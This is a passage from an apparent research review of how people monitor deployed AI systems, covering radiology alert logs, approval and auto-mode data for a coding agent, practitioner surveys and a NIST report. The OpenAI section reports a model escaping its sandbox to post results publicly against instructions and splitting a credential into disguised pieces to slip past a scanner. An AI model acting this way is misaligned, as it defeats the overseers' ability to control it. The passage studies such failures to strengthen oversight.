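None of these experiments had trained operators use a live dashboard for weeks, with errors as rare as in normal use. Such a test would be large but possible. To find out whether a new screen raises the share of errors caught from 60% to 70%, a hospital network would need about 350 errors in each group of reviewers, by conventional statistical standards. If each reviewer checks 120 outputs a day and 1% are wrong, ten reviewers per group would need about six weeks, or somewhat longer if their abilities differ widely. Testing how operators respond to real drift would take much longer,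 because a whole team might see only one or two cases a year, so researchers would have to simulate it, as airlines simulate engine failures to train pilots.

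## Records from systems in use: radiology and language-model agents

Unlike the experiments, logs from hospitals and software companies cover months of ordinary work by trained operators, with real patients or the users' own code at stake. But these operators were not randomly assigned to work with or without a monitor, so if something changes after a tool is introduced, the tool may not be the cause.

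### Alerts for blood clots in the lungs

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an AI tool in a large US academic health system. The tool checks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, on CT scans that doctors order because they suspect one. Eight care sites started using it between August 2019 and July 2022, and the records run from 2012 to 2024.

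If the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a preview of the suspicious image. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. For 53,880 scans, the records contain both the tool's answer and the diagnosis in the signed report:

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
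| Tool flags nothing | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The radiologist and the tool agreed on 96.7% of scans. Because clots are rare, they would have agreed on about 81% even if each had picked the same number of scans at random.

Radiologists rejected about 940 of the tool's flags (16.3%) and reported a clot on about 850 of the scans it had not flagged (1.8%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative answers more readily than positive ones, but the percentages differ mainly because the tool gave about eight times as many negative answers as positive ones.

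The vendor's logs also record what 148 radiologists did with their alerts. The median radiologist moved the mouse over the tool's preview image in 32% of alerts, and the middle half of the group did so in 21% to 45%. This is an imperfect measure of attention, because a radiologist can read the alert, or find the clot on the scan itself, without touching the preview. The logs also don't show how long anyone looked, because they list every radiologist's typical viewing time as exactly one minute, presumably because of rounding.

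The median radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases. The tool therefore rarely helped anyone decide which scan to read first, and worked as a second check on a reading already under way. This timing could protect against automation bias, since a radiologist may form an opinion before seeing the alert. But a median of 14.7 minutes passed between the draft report and the signed one, which is long enough for a radiologist to change the diagnosis in response to an alert. The records contain only the final diagnosis, so they can't show how often that happened.

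The radiologists who looked at the tool's image least often (in 8% of alerts) and those who looked most often (45%) both accepted about 81% of flags. Those who looked in 26% of alerts accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least frequent lookers ignored the alerts, while the most frequent lookers examined them critically and found reasons to reject some. This is plausible, but nobody recorded the radiologists' reasons, and each group had fewer than 40 people.

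### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

In the first year, radiologists rejected almost 30% of the tool's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilised. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, they may have developed automation bias, or the hospitals may have encouraged them to agree with the tool to avoid liability for missed clots. The vendor also improved the interface during these years, and the mix of patients and radiologists changed.

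The rejection rate can't separate learning from automation bias. Suppose the tool raises 100 flags a year, of which 80 show real clots and 20 are false:

| | Real clots rejected | False flags rejected | All rejections | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 | 18 | 30 | 14 |
| Second year, after learning | 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Second year, with less careful checking | 5 | 7 | 12 | 18 |

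Radiologists reject 12 flags in both versions of the second year, but they make fewer than half as many wrong decisions in the version where they have learned. To find out which version is closer to the truth, independent experts would have to reread a sample of accepted and rejected flags from both years without seeing the tool's answer. The study did not include this check.

Follow-up scans are the nearest substitute for knowing whether the radiologist or the tool was right the first time. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had first reported a clot that the tool did not flag, the two agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. When the radiologist had rejected a flag, they agreed on no clot in 65% of cases and on a clot in 31%. These figures are weak evidence because a treated clot can dissolve within a month, a new one can form, and doctors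 don't choose patients for a second scan at random. The percentages also appear to come from only 48 and 26 patients, respectively.

Rejection rates varied widely between radiologists, which averages don't show. Radiologists at the 95th percentile for rejection rate rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. The median radiologist went from rejecting 20% to almost none. A safety team could begin its rereading with the radiologists at these extremes, because people who treat similar flags so differently are unlikely to be equally accurate.

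Radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What happened to speed and accuracy

The average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis rose slightly, from 3.57 hours before the tool was introduced to 3.72 hours afterward. For patients whom radiologists diagnosed with a clot, it rose by 23 minutes, from 3.23 to 3.61 hours, even though a reordered queue should help these patients most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe speed as stable and suggest that radiologists took longer to review flagged findings. Longer review alone is unlikely to explain a 23-minute rise, because a report typically takes about 15 minutes from draft to signature. The measured time also includes the wait for the scanner, which the tool does not affect.

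The paper treats the workload figures as signs of higher productivity, because the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4 while total scans rose by only 16%. But the 16% compares the total for more than seven years before the tool with the total for two to five years after it, depending on the site. Monthly volume grew far more, from about 300 scans in 2013 to at least 1,200 in 2021. Ten scans a month is also a very small part of a radiologist's work, so the number could double for many reasons, including changes in staffing. A 2021 study by Schmuelling and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that reporting was no faster nine months after another hospital introduced AI for the same diagnosis.

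The records can't show whether diagnoses became more accurate, because the scans have no independent label. Radiologists reported a clot on 10.1% of scans before the tool and 10.3% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The similar rates could mean that the tool changed very little, or that it led to some additional correct diagnoses and prevented a similar number of false ones.

In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' data, deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients, which is more than chance would explain, although they describe mortality as roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year hardly changed (11.71% and 11.84%). The 30-day rise isn't good evidence that the tool did harm, because the COVID-19 pandemic began a few months after the largest sites adopted it, and the share of scans from emergency departments grew from 56% to 75%. For the same reasons, steady mortality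 would not have shown that the tool was safe.

A better comparison would use the different dates on which sites adopted the tool. If outcomes changed at sites that had just received it but not at sites still waiting, the tool would be a more likely cause. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan this analysis, but it may not be very precise because the three largest sites, with 75% of the scans, all started within two weeks of one another.

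### Whether these records would reveal a declining model

The study did not measure whether the tool became less accurate over its five years of use, but its records show which signals a hospital would have had if accuracy had fallen.

The clearest sign that the tool had got worse would be a rise in the number of clots that radiologists reported and the tool had not flagged. That sign depends on radiologists not trusting the tool too much. Suppose the tool starts to miss an extra 20 clots per 1,000 scans, perhaps after a change in scanning protocol. The health system had about 900 scans a month with both readings, so the tool would miss 18 more clots a month. Radiologists normally reported about 14 clots a month that the tool had not flagged. If they found all the extra ones, the number would rise to 32, which a safety team could hardly overlook. If they had come to rely on the tool when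 it flagged nothing, and found only a quarter of the extra clots, the number would be about 19, which is within normal variation.

Counting flags doesn't have this weakness. The number of flags would fall from about 96 a month to 78, which is at the edge of normal variation for one month but would be a clear change over three. The safety team would still have to reread a random sample of unflagged scans to find the cause.

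Radiologists' disagreement with the tool is a useful monitoring signal only while they read scans independently of it. In the study, they added diagnoses to 2% to 3% of unflagged scans each year. This steady rate is consistent with a stable tool, but also with a slowly declining one whose users check it less and less.

### Where a person can step into an agent's run

Overseeing an AI agent differs from checking a scan because the agent takes many actions, and each one can change the situation for the next. To make a run reviewable, the trace needs to include the user's instructions and any approval a person gave, as well as the agent's actions. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, call this an activity journal. Under their proposal, which is conceptual and has no data, a run has three stages (initiation, active operation and completion), and the person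 sets the goal, data sources and limits before the agent starts.

People can intervene at four points:

| Point | What the person can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Approve a plan and restrict the tools | Nobody knows yet what the agent will encounter |
| Before an action | Approve or refuse it | The number of requests can be overwhelming |
| During the run | Interrupt the agent | The person has to be watching |
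| After an action | Review it and undo it | Some effects are permanent |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent asked users by default to approve every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users can also ask for a plan first, interrupt at any time, and restore earlier versions of their files if they use version control.

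Actions an agent takes outside its own files are harder to undo. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent was supposed to ask a colleague for information. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to the colleague's name, messaged someone else, and waited for a reply for the rest of the run. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

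Wang and colleagues found that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to recover 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. In 72% of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the mistake while there was still time to correct it, so people reading the traces would often have had evidence of the problem. The agents ignored that evidence in 88% of these cases. A language model annotated the runs, which came from public test collections, so the percentages may not apply to deployed agents.

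### The survey of 86 deployed systems

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they keep those agents under control. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses. Of those responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, which the paper calls "deployed" agents.

Of these agents, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep agents controllable and reliable. Most (66%) also allow the agent minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a check. In the interviews, developers said they often released agents to their own employees first, because errors there have milder consequences and people are available to catch them. Even when customers used the system, an expert usually verified the final output.

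The survey also found that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation, in which people assess how well an agent works, for example by having experts judge its answers. This can happen before release or on a sample of cases, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents need a person to approve their actions. Teams rely on people partly because suitable automated tests are scarce. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams used expert feedback or compared versions on real users instead of using formal benchmarks.

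One interviewed team reported that a newer model can break a working agent, because developers tune the agent's instructions to a particular model's behavior. This failure resembles drift, although neither the users nor their requests had changed. The team therefore kept older models running alongside the new ones.

The percentages are rough. With 86 systems, the margin of error on the 68% would be about ten percentage points even in a random sample, and this sample came largely from events at Berkeley and the researchers' professional networks. Respondents could also skip questions. Most importantly, developers described their own systems, and nobody checked the ten-step limit against traces. Pan and colleagues collected the answers between April and November 2025, before much of the shift to longer runs that companies reported in 2026.

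### How often users approve and interrupt a coding agent

Anthropic has published more data on approvals than most companies, but outsiders can't check its figures against the logs. The company also has an interest in people using its agent more.

Anthropic's February 2026 study covered millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Among experienced users, the share was over 40%, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that the agent stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it.

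Experienced users may be switching from approving each step to watching the whole run, which would be a move from in the loop to on the loop. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they watch more closely. Users who approve each command can stop the agent by refusing one. Once they turn off approval requests, they have to interrupt it instead, so the same amount of correction would produce more interruptions.

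The rise in automatic approval also has several possible causes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, includes the caveat that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they preferred. Selection could contribute too, because people who distrust the agent are less likely to use it for hundreds of sessions.

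Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off altogether. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

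### Replacing most approvals with a classifier

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a classifier decides about most actions in the user's place. The steps are:

1. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits within the project folder, which the user can undo.
2. For other actions, a fast classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's own explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision.
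3. If the fast check finds a possible danger, the classifier reasons through the same material more carefully.
4. If it still finds the action dangerous, it blocks it, and the agent looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

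To compare the classifier with people, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a general coding study. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The results, including the two combinations that follow from Anthropic's figures, were:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
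| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in attention over long watches, but session length may not be the only cause. Testers who click through without reading handle more requests, so they may have made up a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real ones can be harder to spot.

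Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a language model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This difference doesn't establish that auto mode prevented harm, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The safety software may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in the two modes, for instance by picking up actions that auto mode had already blocked.

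Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans since 14 August 2026. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use. None of its figures measure careful review by someone who knows the system, so they don't contradict this advice.

### OpenAI's monitor for sequences of actions

Even an attentive reviewer who checks actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence, because each step may look harmless. OpenAI encountered this with a model trained to work alone for long periods, which a limited number of its staff were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes two cases.

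In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only in Slack, the company's chat, but the challenge's instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the outside internet, and then posted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

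In the other case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because the model's code contained an access credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the code ran, so the scanner never detected the complete credential.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and checks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the trace and decides whether the work should continue.

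Engineers then reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This is useful evidence that a company can notice such behaviour in limited use, withdraw a model and return it with closer monitoring. It is much weaker evidence of how well the monitor works. OpenAI reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate, although it says the first version was deliberately cautious and engineers have since reduced unnecessary interruptions. The rerun used situations OpenAI already knew about, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. Since the training and the monitor changed together, the quiet weeks could be due to either change.

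The severity ratings also need independent review. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but an independent reviewer might rate it as more serious based on what it could have done.

### Trust or inattention

Someone alerted by OpenAI's monitor can still click "continue" without reading, so the value of all these arrangements depends on whether people review what they approve. A high approval rate can occur with either good or bad oversight. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and someone who approves every command without reading approves 100%.

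The experiment with planted commands is more informative because the right answer was known. If the testers refused ordinary commands as often as Claude Code's users do, 3% of the time, their d′ would be about 0.8, where 0 means guessing, which is slightly worse than radiologist C's in the earlier example. This estimate combines data from two groups of people because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, but it suggests inattention more than justified trust.

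Other figures suggest the opposite. Users who reject 39% of plans evidently read them, although they may be asking for a different approach rather than correcting an error. According to gu-log, interventions among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People have good reason to step in less when the agent succeeds more often. Turning off approvals can also be sensible if the agent works on disposable files in a sealed environment, and an approval log usually doesn't record what was at stake.

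Better records could separate the two explanations:

| What to record | Justified trust | Inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Response to planted dangerous actions | People refuse most of them | People approve most of them |
| Time spent on each request | Longer for riskier actions | Equally short for all |
| Approvals after an update makes the agent worse | They fall | They stay the same |
| Approved actions that people later reverse | Rare | Common |

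Planted actions give the most direct answer, and software companies can use them easily because, as in Anthropic's study, only the text on the screen has to change. They would be harder to use in a hospital, where a false alert about a real patient could delay treatment. Blind rereading of a random sample would serve the same purpose there.

An update that makes a system worse is a natural test of whether users are checking its actions. When a new model breaks a working agent, as happened to the team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, attentive users should start refusing more of its actions within days. If the approval rate stays at 97% while errors rise, the approvals were not an effective check even before the update. A company could test this with logs it already has, provided it also labels a random sample of the approved actions.

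## Surveys, focus groups and workshops with practitioners

Researchers have to ask practitioners why a team chose one monitor over another, what it decided not to measure, and how an engineer found the cause of a fault. Logs show what operators clicked, but they don't record this information. But practitioners can describe only the failures they noticed, and few researchers check their descriptions.

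### Which problems teams meet

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning systems. Sixty-three were unpaid and responded to advertisements and messages on social media, and 28 came through Prolific, an online panel that paid them £6 an hour. About four in five lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and just over half had at most three years' experience with machine learning. The results therefore apply better to small, fairly inexperienced teams than to a bank or hospital with its own safety staff.

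Seventy percent of respondents had encountered problems in a deployed system. Wrong or declining outputs made up 38% of the problems they described, slow responses 25%, overloaded or faulty infrastructure 14%, security and privacy violations 11%, and unfairness 8%. Respondents blamed wrong outputs on drift, badly formatted data, unusual cases and unreliable third-party language models. Ordinary software monitoring can detect slow responses and infrastructure faults, which made up about two-fifths of the problems. Unfairness is much harder to notice, and only a small share of respondents monitored it, so 8% may be an underestimate.

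About 77% of respondents monitored their systems, most of them with automated tools. Three-quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring may reveal failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, but teams may also start monitoring because something has gone wrong. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Respondents also estimated how long they take to find and fix a problem. Of these, 44% said one or two days, and about 40% said three days or more. The question combined finding with fixing, so the answers don't show how long detection alone takes. The estimates also leave out failures that nobody has found yet.

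### How engineers trace a fault

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 people from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, online communities for machine learning engineers, and their own contacts. Each group discussed real incidents for roughly an hour, using a poster that showed the parts of a system.

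The accounts are more concrete than survey answers, but the researchers did not compare them with dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit in front of colleagues that they had ignored an alert. All but two participants were technical staff, so the groups reveal little about how managers or customers see the same failures.

The teams recorded the model's predictions more often than anything else:

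| What teams record | Example | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Share of cases the model marks as positive | 6 of 7 |
| Inputs as the model receives them | Share of missing values | 5 of 7 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | How often the system intervenes | 4 of 7 |
| Outcomes | Share of customers who buy | 4 of 7 |
| Running of the model | Response time | 3 of 7 |
| Map of the data's path to the model | Which tables feed which others | 2 of 7 |
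| Rules about plausible values | Age must be between 18 and 100 | 2 of 7 |

Almost any fault earlier in the system can shift the predictions, so a shift is a useful first sign of a problem but doesn't identify the fault. Engineers then check the inputs, compare groups of customers, trace the data back to their source, and look for recent changes in code or settings.

At a financial technology company, the predictions shifted for every group of customers, though in different ways. A holiday or sales campaign would usually affect only some groups, so the team suspected an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the company's data. At an online retailer, an engineer noticed that the model was processing far fewer cases than usual and found that one of its inputs was arriving empty.

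A map of the data's path can save a lot of time when tracing a fault. One bank's software generated a map automatically, so when the number of usable records fell, the team quickly saw which filter had removed them. The financial technology company had no map, and it once spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting where data entered the system. The two cases illustrate the benefit of a map, but they can't show how much time it saves because the faults and organisations were different.

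### What teams do not record

Participants in five of the seven sessions had no systematic overview of how the parts of their system depended on one another. Most teams kept old versions of their code and settings, but their tools did not match the time of a change with the time of an alert, so an engineer had to think of comparing them.

Teams also rarely recorded events outside the system. When a metric changed, they asked business analysts whether a marketing campaign or supply problem could explain it. Without records of these events, automatic retraining is risky. One participant described models that adapted to a temporary event and then performed worse after it ended.

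Much of the knowledge about what a correct output looks like was also not written down. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one participant said, because colleagues reported outputs that looked odd. Such reports can catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, but only if someone looks at the faulty output. Colleagues can also disagree about what is correct. Some data scientists considered a model correct if its predictions matched how often an event happened, while business staff wanted it to trigger a steady number of actions.

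Outcomes were the hardest to record. They arrived late, and teams could not tell whether a change in sales came from the model or from something else. The system's actions could also hide what would have happened without them. Two teams dealt with this by not acting on the predictions for a small group of customers, much as a bank could approve a few loans at random to learn who repays. Others could not do this because of regulation or the cost of leaving a case untreated.

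Leest and colleagues found that none of the participants used the more advanced research methods, such as causal diagrams of how the data arise. Feng and colleagues propose corrections for models that affect the outcomes they predict, but these corrections depend on such diagrams, so the teams were not yet ready to use them.

### What overseers want from the screen and the job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops about checking single outputs, whereas the focus groups were about watching whole systems. Groups of three with backgrounds in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that graded student answers. They had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, less than 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed what had helped or frustrated them, and in a second session they designed their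 ideal screen on paper.

Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Some liked choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep an overseer motivated, but it is a poor way to find errors if the AI mostly makes them on difficult answers.

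Their wishes came down to four needs:

- a clear understanding of their role and what they are responsible for
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the work
- contact with other overseers and a way to exchange information with the AI

An employer could fairly easily meet the first and last of these wishes. A hospital could tell radiologists which errors matter most and let them see cases that colleagues found difficult. The wish for insight into the AI's decisions is harder to act on, because explanations did not help people reject wrong advice in some experiments.

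Faas and colleagues linked these needs to a psychological theory in which good work is stimulating, lets people use and develop their skills, gives them autonomy and contact with others, and makes tolerable demands. On this view, boredom is also a safety problem, because a bored overseer may stop trying. The workshops support the theory only weakly, since they had twelve participants and an artificial task, and the time limit probably caused some of the frustration. The results are participants' preferences about screens, and do not show whether people using those screens would catch more grading errors.

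### The six categories of NIST AI 800-4

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, reports the broadest consultation. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 invited outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. In all, about 200 outside experts took part. The staff also reviewed 87 papers.

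They drafted a set of monitoring categories from the first 23 papers, partly by asking three language models to classify the abstracts, and revised the draft after participants had commented on it. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments into the final six categories, and staff sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way:

| Category | Question it answers | Difficulties that participants or papers report |
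|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting drift, missing labels, choosing a baseline |
| Operations | Does the service run consistently? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | Little knowledge of who uses it, what they intend and how it changes their behaviour |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
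| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Changing rules, little tracking of forbidden uses |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | No agreed measures, harms spread thinly over many people |

For the head-scan tool, a missed bleed would fall under functionality and a failed connection to the AI server under operations. If radiologists gradually stopped questioning the tool, that would fall under human factors. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, but the table is a useful reminder that a team can monitor the model closely and still overlook its users.

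Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. This is plausible, but the two shares were counted differently. Every workshop comment counted, so one talkative participant could add several, whereas a paper counted at most once per category, however much of it dealt with that category. The 87 papers are also not a representative sample of research, because staff chose the first ones and added others that participants recommended.

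Not all the participants ran AI systems. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as organisations that deploy or distribute AI, though they could choose more than one role. NIST staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the published quotations are approximate. Most of the comments under human factors concern ordinary users, for example whether a chatbot flatters them, so they are weaker evidence about what operators and reviewers need.

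### Barriers between an anomaly and a response

Workshop participants complained that they had no agreed standards for what to measure or how. This is partly because the right metric depends on the use, so a bank and a hospital need different ones. Some participants said that this variety prevented them from building one monitoring platform for all their systems. A common standard might therefore have to specify how teams choose and document a metric without prescribing the metric itself.

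Participants were also unsure what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly, or who had the authority to act. A team should write down the response and the responsible person for each condition it monitors. Otherwise, even an accurate alert can leave several people waiting for someone else to decide.

Privacy limits what a team can log. A log that would help a hospital investigate a missed bleed might contain the scan, the patient's details and the radiologist's comments. Even with names removed, the times and details of an AI agent's actions can reveal who was using it. Companies may also lack consent to share logs, or may have promised business customers not to. Some developers publish only summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with its Clio tool, but a summary leaves out details that an investigator may need. Clio's developers, cited by Rao and colleagues, describe this as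 a trade-off between privacy and detail.

The information is also split between organisations. The vendor of a head-scan tool knows how it trained the model, while the hospital knows which flags radiologists rejected and what happened to the patients. Either could miss a failure that would be clear from the combined records. Contracts can require the two to share data, but participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. Employees who use AI services through personal accounts create another gap, because their employer may not know the system is in use. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, there may be no central operator to monitor it.

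The warning that people may be unable to follow fast, complex systems in real time comes from a cited paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, not from the workshops. Workshop participants raised related but more practical questions, such as how to combine human reviewers with a language model that acts as judge, and how to pay for the reviewers. Some said that vendors would have no reason to build monitoring until customers wanted it. The consultation did not measure how many outputs a reviewer can check, so it gives no figure for when human review becomes impractical.

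### Recurring complaints and attempted fixes

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from the group behind the 91-person survey, indicates how common these complaints are. It covers 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature, such as preprints, blogs and vendors' websites. The most common complaint, in 31 sources, is difficulty finding which part of a system caused a fault, which matches the accounts from the focus groups. Existing tools help engineers search for the cause after a failure, but diagnosing it automatically remains an open problem.

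For other complaints, the review also counts how many sources propose some kind of fix:

| Complaint | Sources reporting it | Sources offering a fix | What they have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear ownership and missing skills | 30 | 10 | Simpler dashboards, documentation, process guides |
| Balancing coverage, cost and false alarms | 19 | 9 | General guidance, adjusting monitors after evaluations |
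| Poor alerts and thresholds | 15 | 19 | Statistical tests, thresholds that adapt to the data |
| Missing or late labels | 15 | 8 | Substitute measures, such as user behaviour |
| Privacy | 10 | 6 | Access controls, audit trails |
| No agreed standards | 9 | 2 | Checklists, process frameworks |
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 | Statistical tests, comparisons between time periods |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 | Sampling, smaller evaluation models |

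Fixes outnumber complaints for problems that software can help with, such as drift, alerts and cost. There are fewer fixes for problems that require organisations to agree on something, such as who owns a monitor. A simpler dashboard may let more people read the metrics, but the organisation still has to decide who suspends the system.

The review's counts should be read with caution. Only about a third of the mentions of complaints come from studies of practitioners, and about a quarter come from the websites of vendors, who have a reason to describe problems that their products solve. The review also presumably includes the 91-person survey and the seven focus groups, so its totals don't independently confirm their findings. It counts a problem as addressed if a source tackles at least one aspect of it, whether or not the attempt worked.

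There is little evidence that the proposed tools and methods work. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a tool or method, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on fixed data or in other controlled conditions, and nine report tests in a live system. Only two of the controlled tests involved practitioners. Drift in the inputs is among the most commonly monitored properties, but the review found only two sources that monitor changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers. This is consistent with the theoretical problem that such changes can be undetectable without new labels.

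Practitioners' answers about labels are less consistent. In the 91-person survey, poor or missing data, including missing labels, made up only 8% of the reported challenges. Teams may have got used to working without labels, or may have thought first of the tools they struggle with every day, so the low figure doesn't show that labels are easy to get.

### Alert thresholds and alert fatigue

Teams in the survey relied heavily on alerts sent when a metric such as accuracy or response time crossed a set limit, and they often adjusted these limits by hand. In the focus groups, one team knew that about 5% of cases should be positive, so it would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that either the customers or the model had changed. Another team had too many false alarms from single metrics and began to act only when several moved together, for example when missing inputs rose and the predictions shifted.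 This reduced false alarms but could miss a fault that appears in only one metric.

In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, only 34% of respondents, or about 31 people, answered the question about challenges. Of the challenges they described, 40% concerned the cost of monitoring and the extra work of learning new monitoring tools, adapting them and dealing with false alarms. Alert fatigue is among these complaints, but the survey gives no separate figure for it. Another 31% concerned setting up monitors, including choosing thresholds. When asked what they would improve, respondents most often chose automatic setup of monitors, followed by better monitoring of the model's performance.

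Other sources that mention alert fatigue add little evidence of how common it is. Participants in two of the seven focus groups reported many false positives. NIST AI 800-4 uses the term for users who ignore pop-up requests for feedback, which is a different problem from operators ignoring warnings. The literature review's count of 15 sources with complaints about alerts includes those that report any difficulty with thresholds. Neither the survey nor the focus groups measured how many alerts people received, how many were false, or how many real ones people missed as a result.

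A team can't tell whether it needs a better monitor, more reviewers or shorter shifts without data on its alerts and how people handle them. It could record when each alert arrived, when someone opened it and whether it turned out to be real, and check a sample of the alerts that people dismissed.

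## Incident reports: how failures stayed unnoticed

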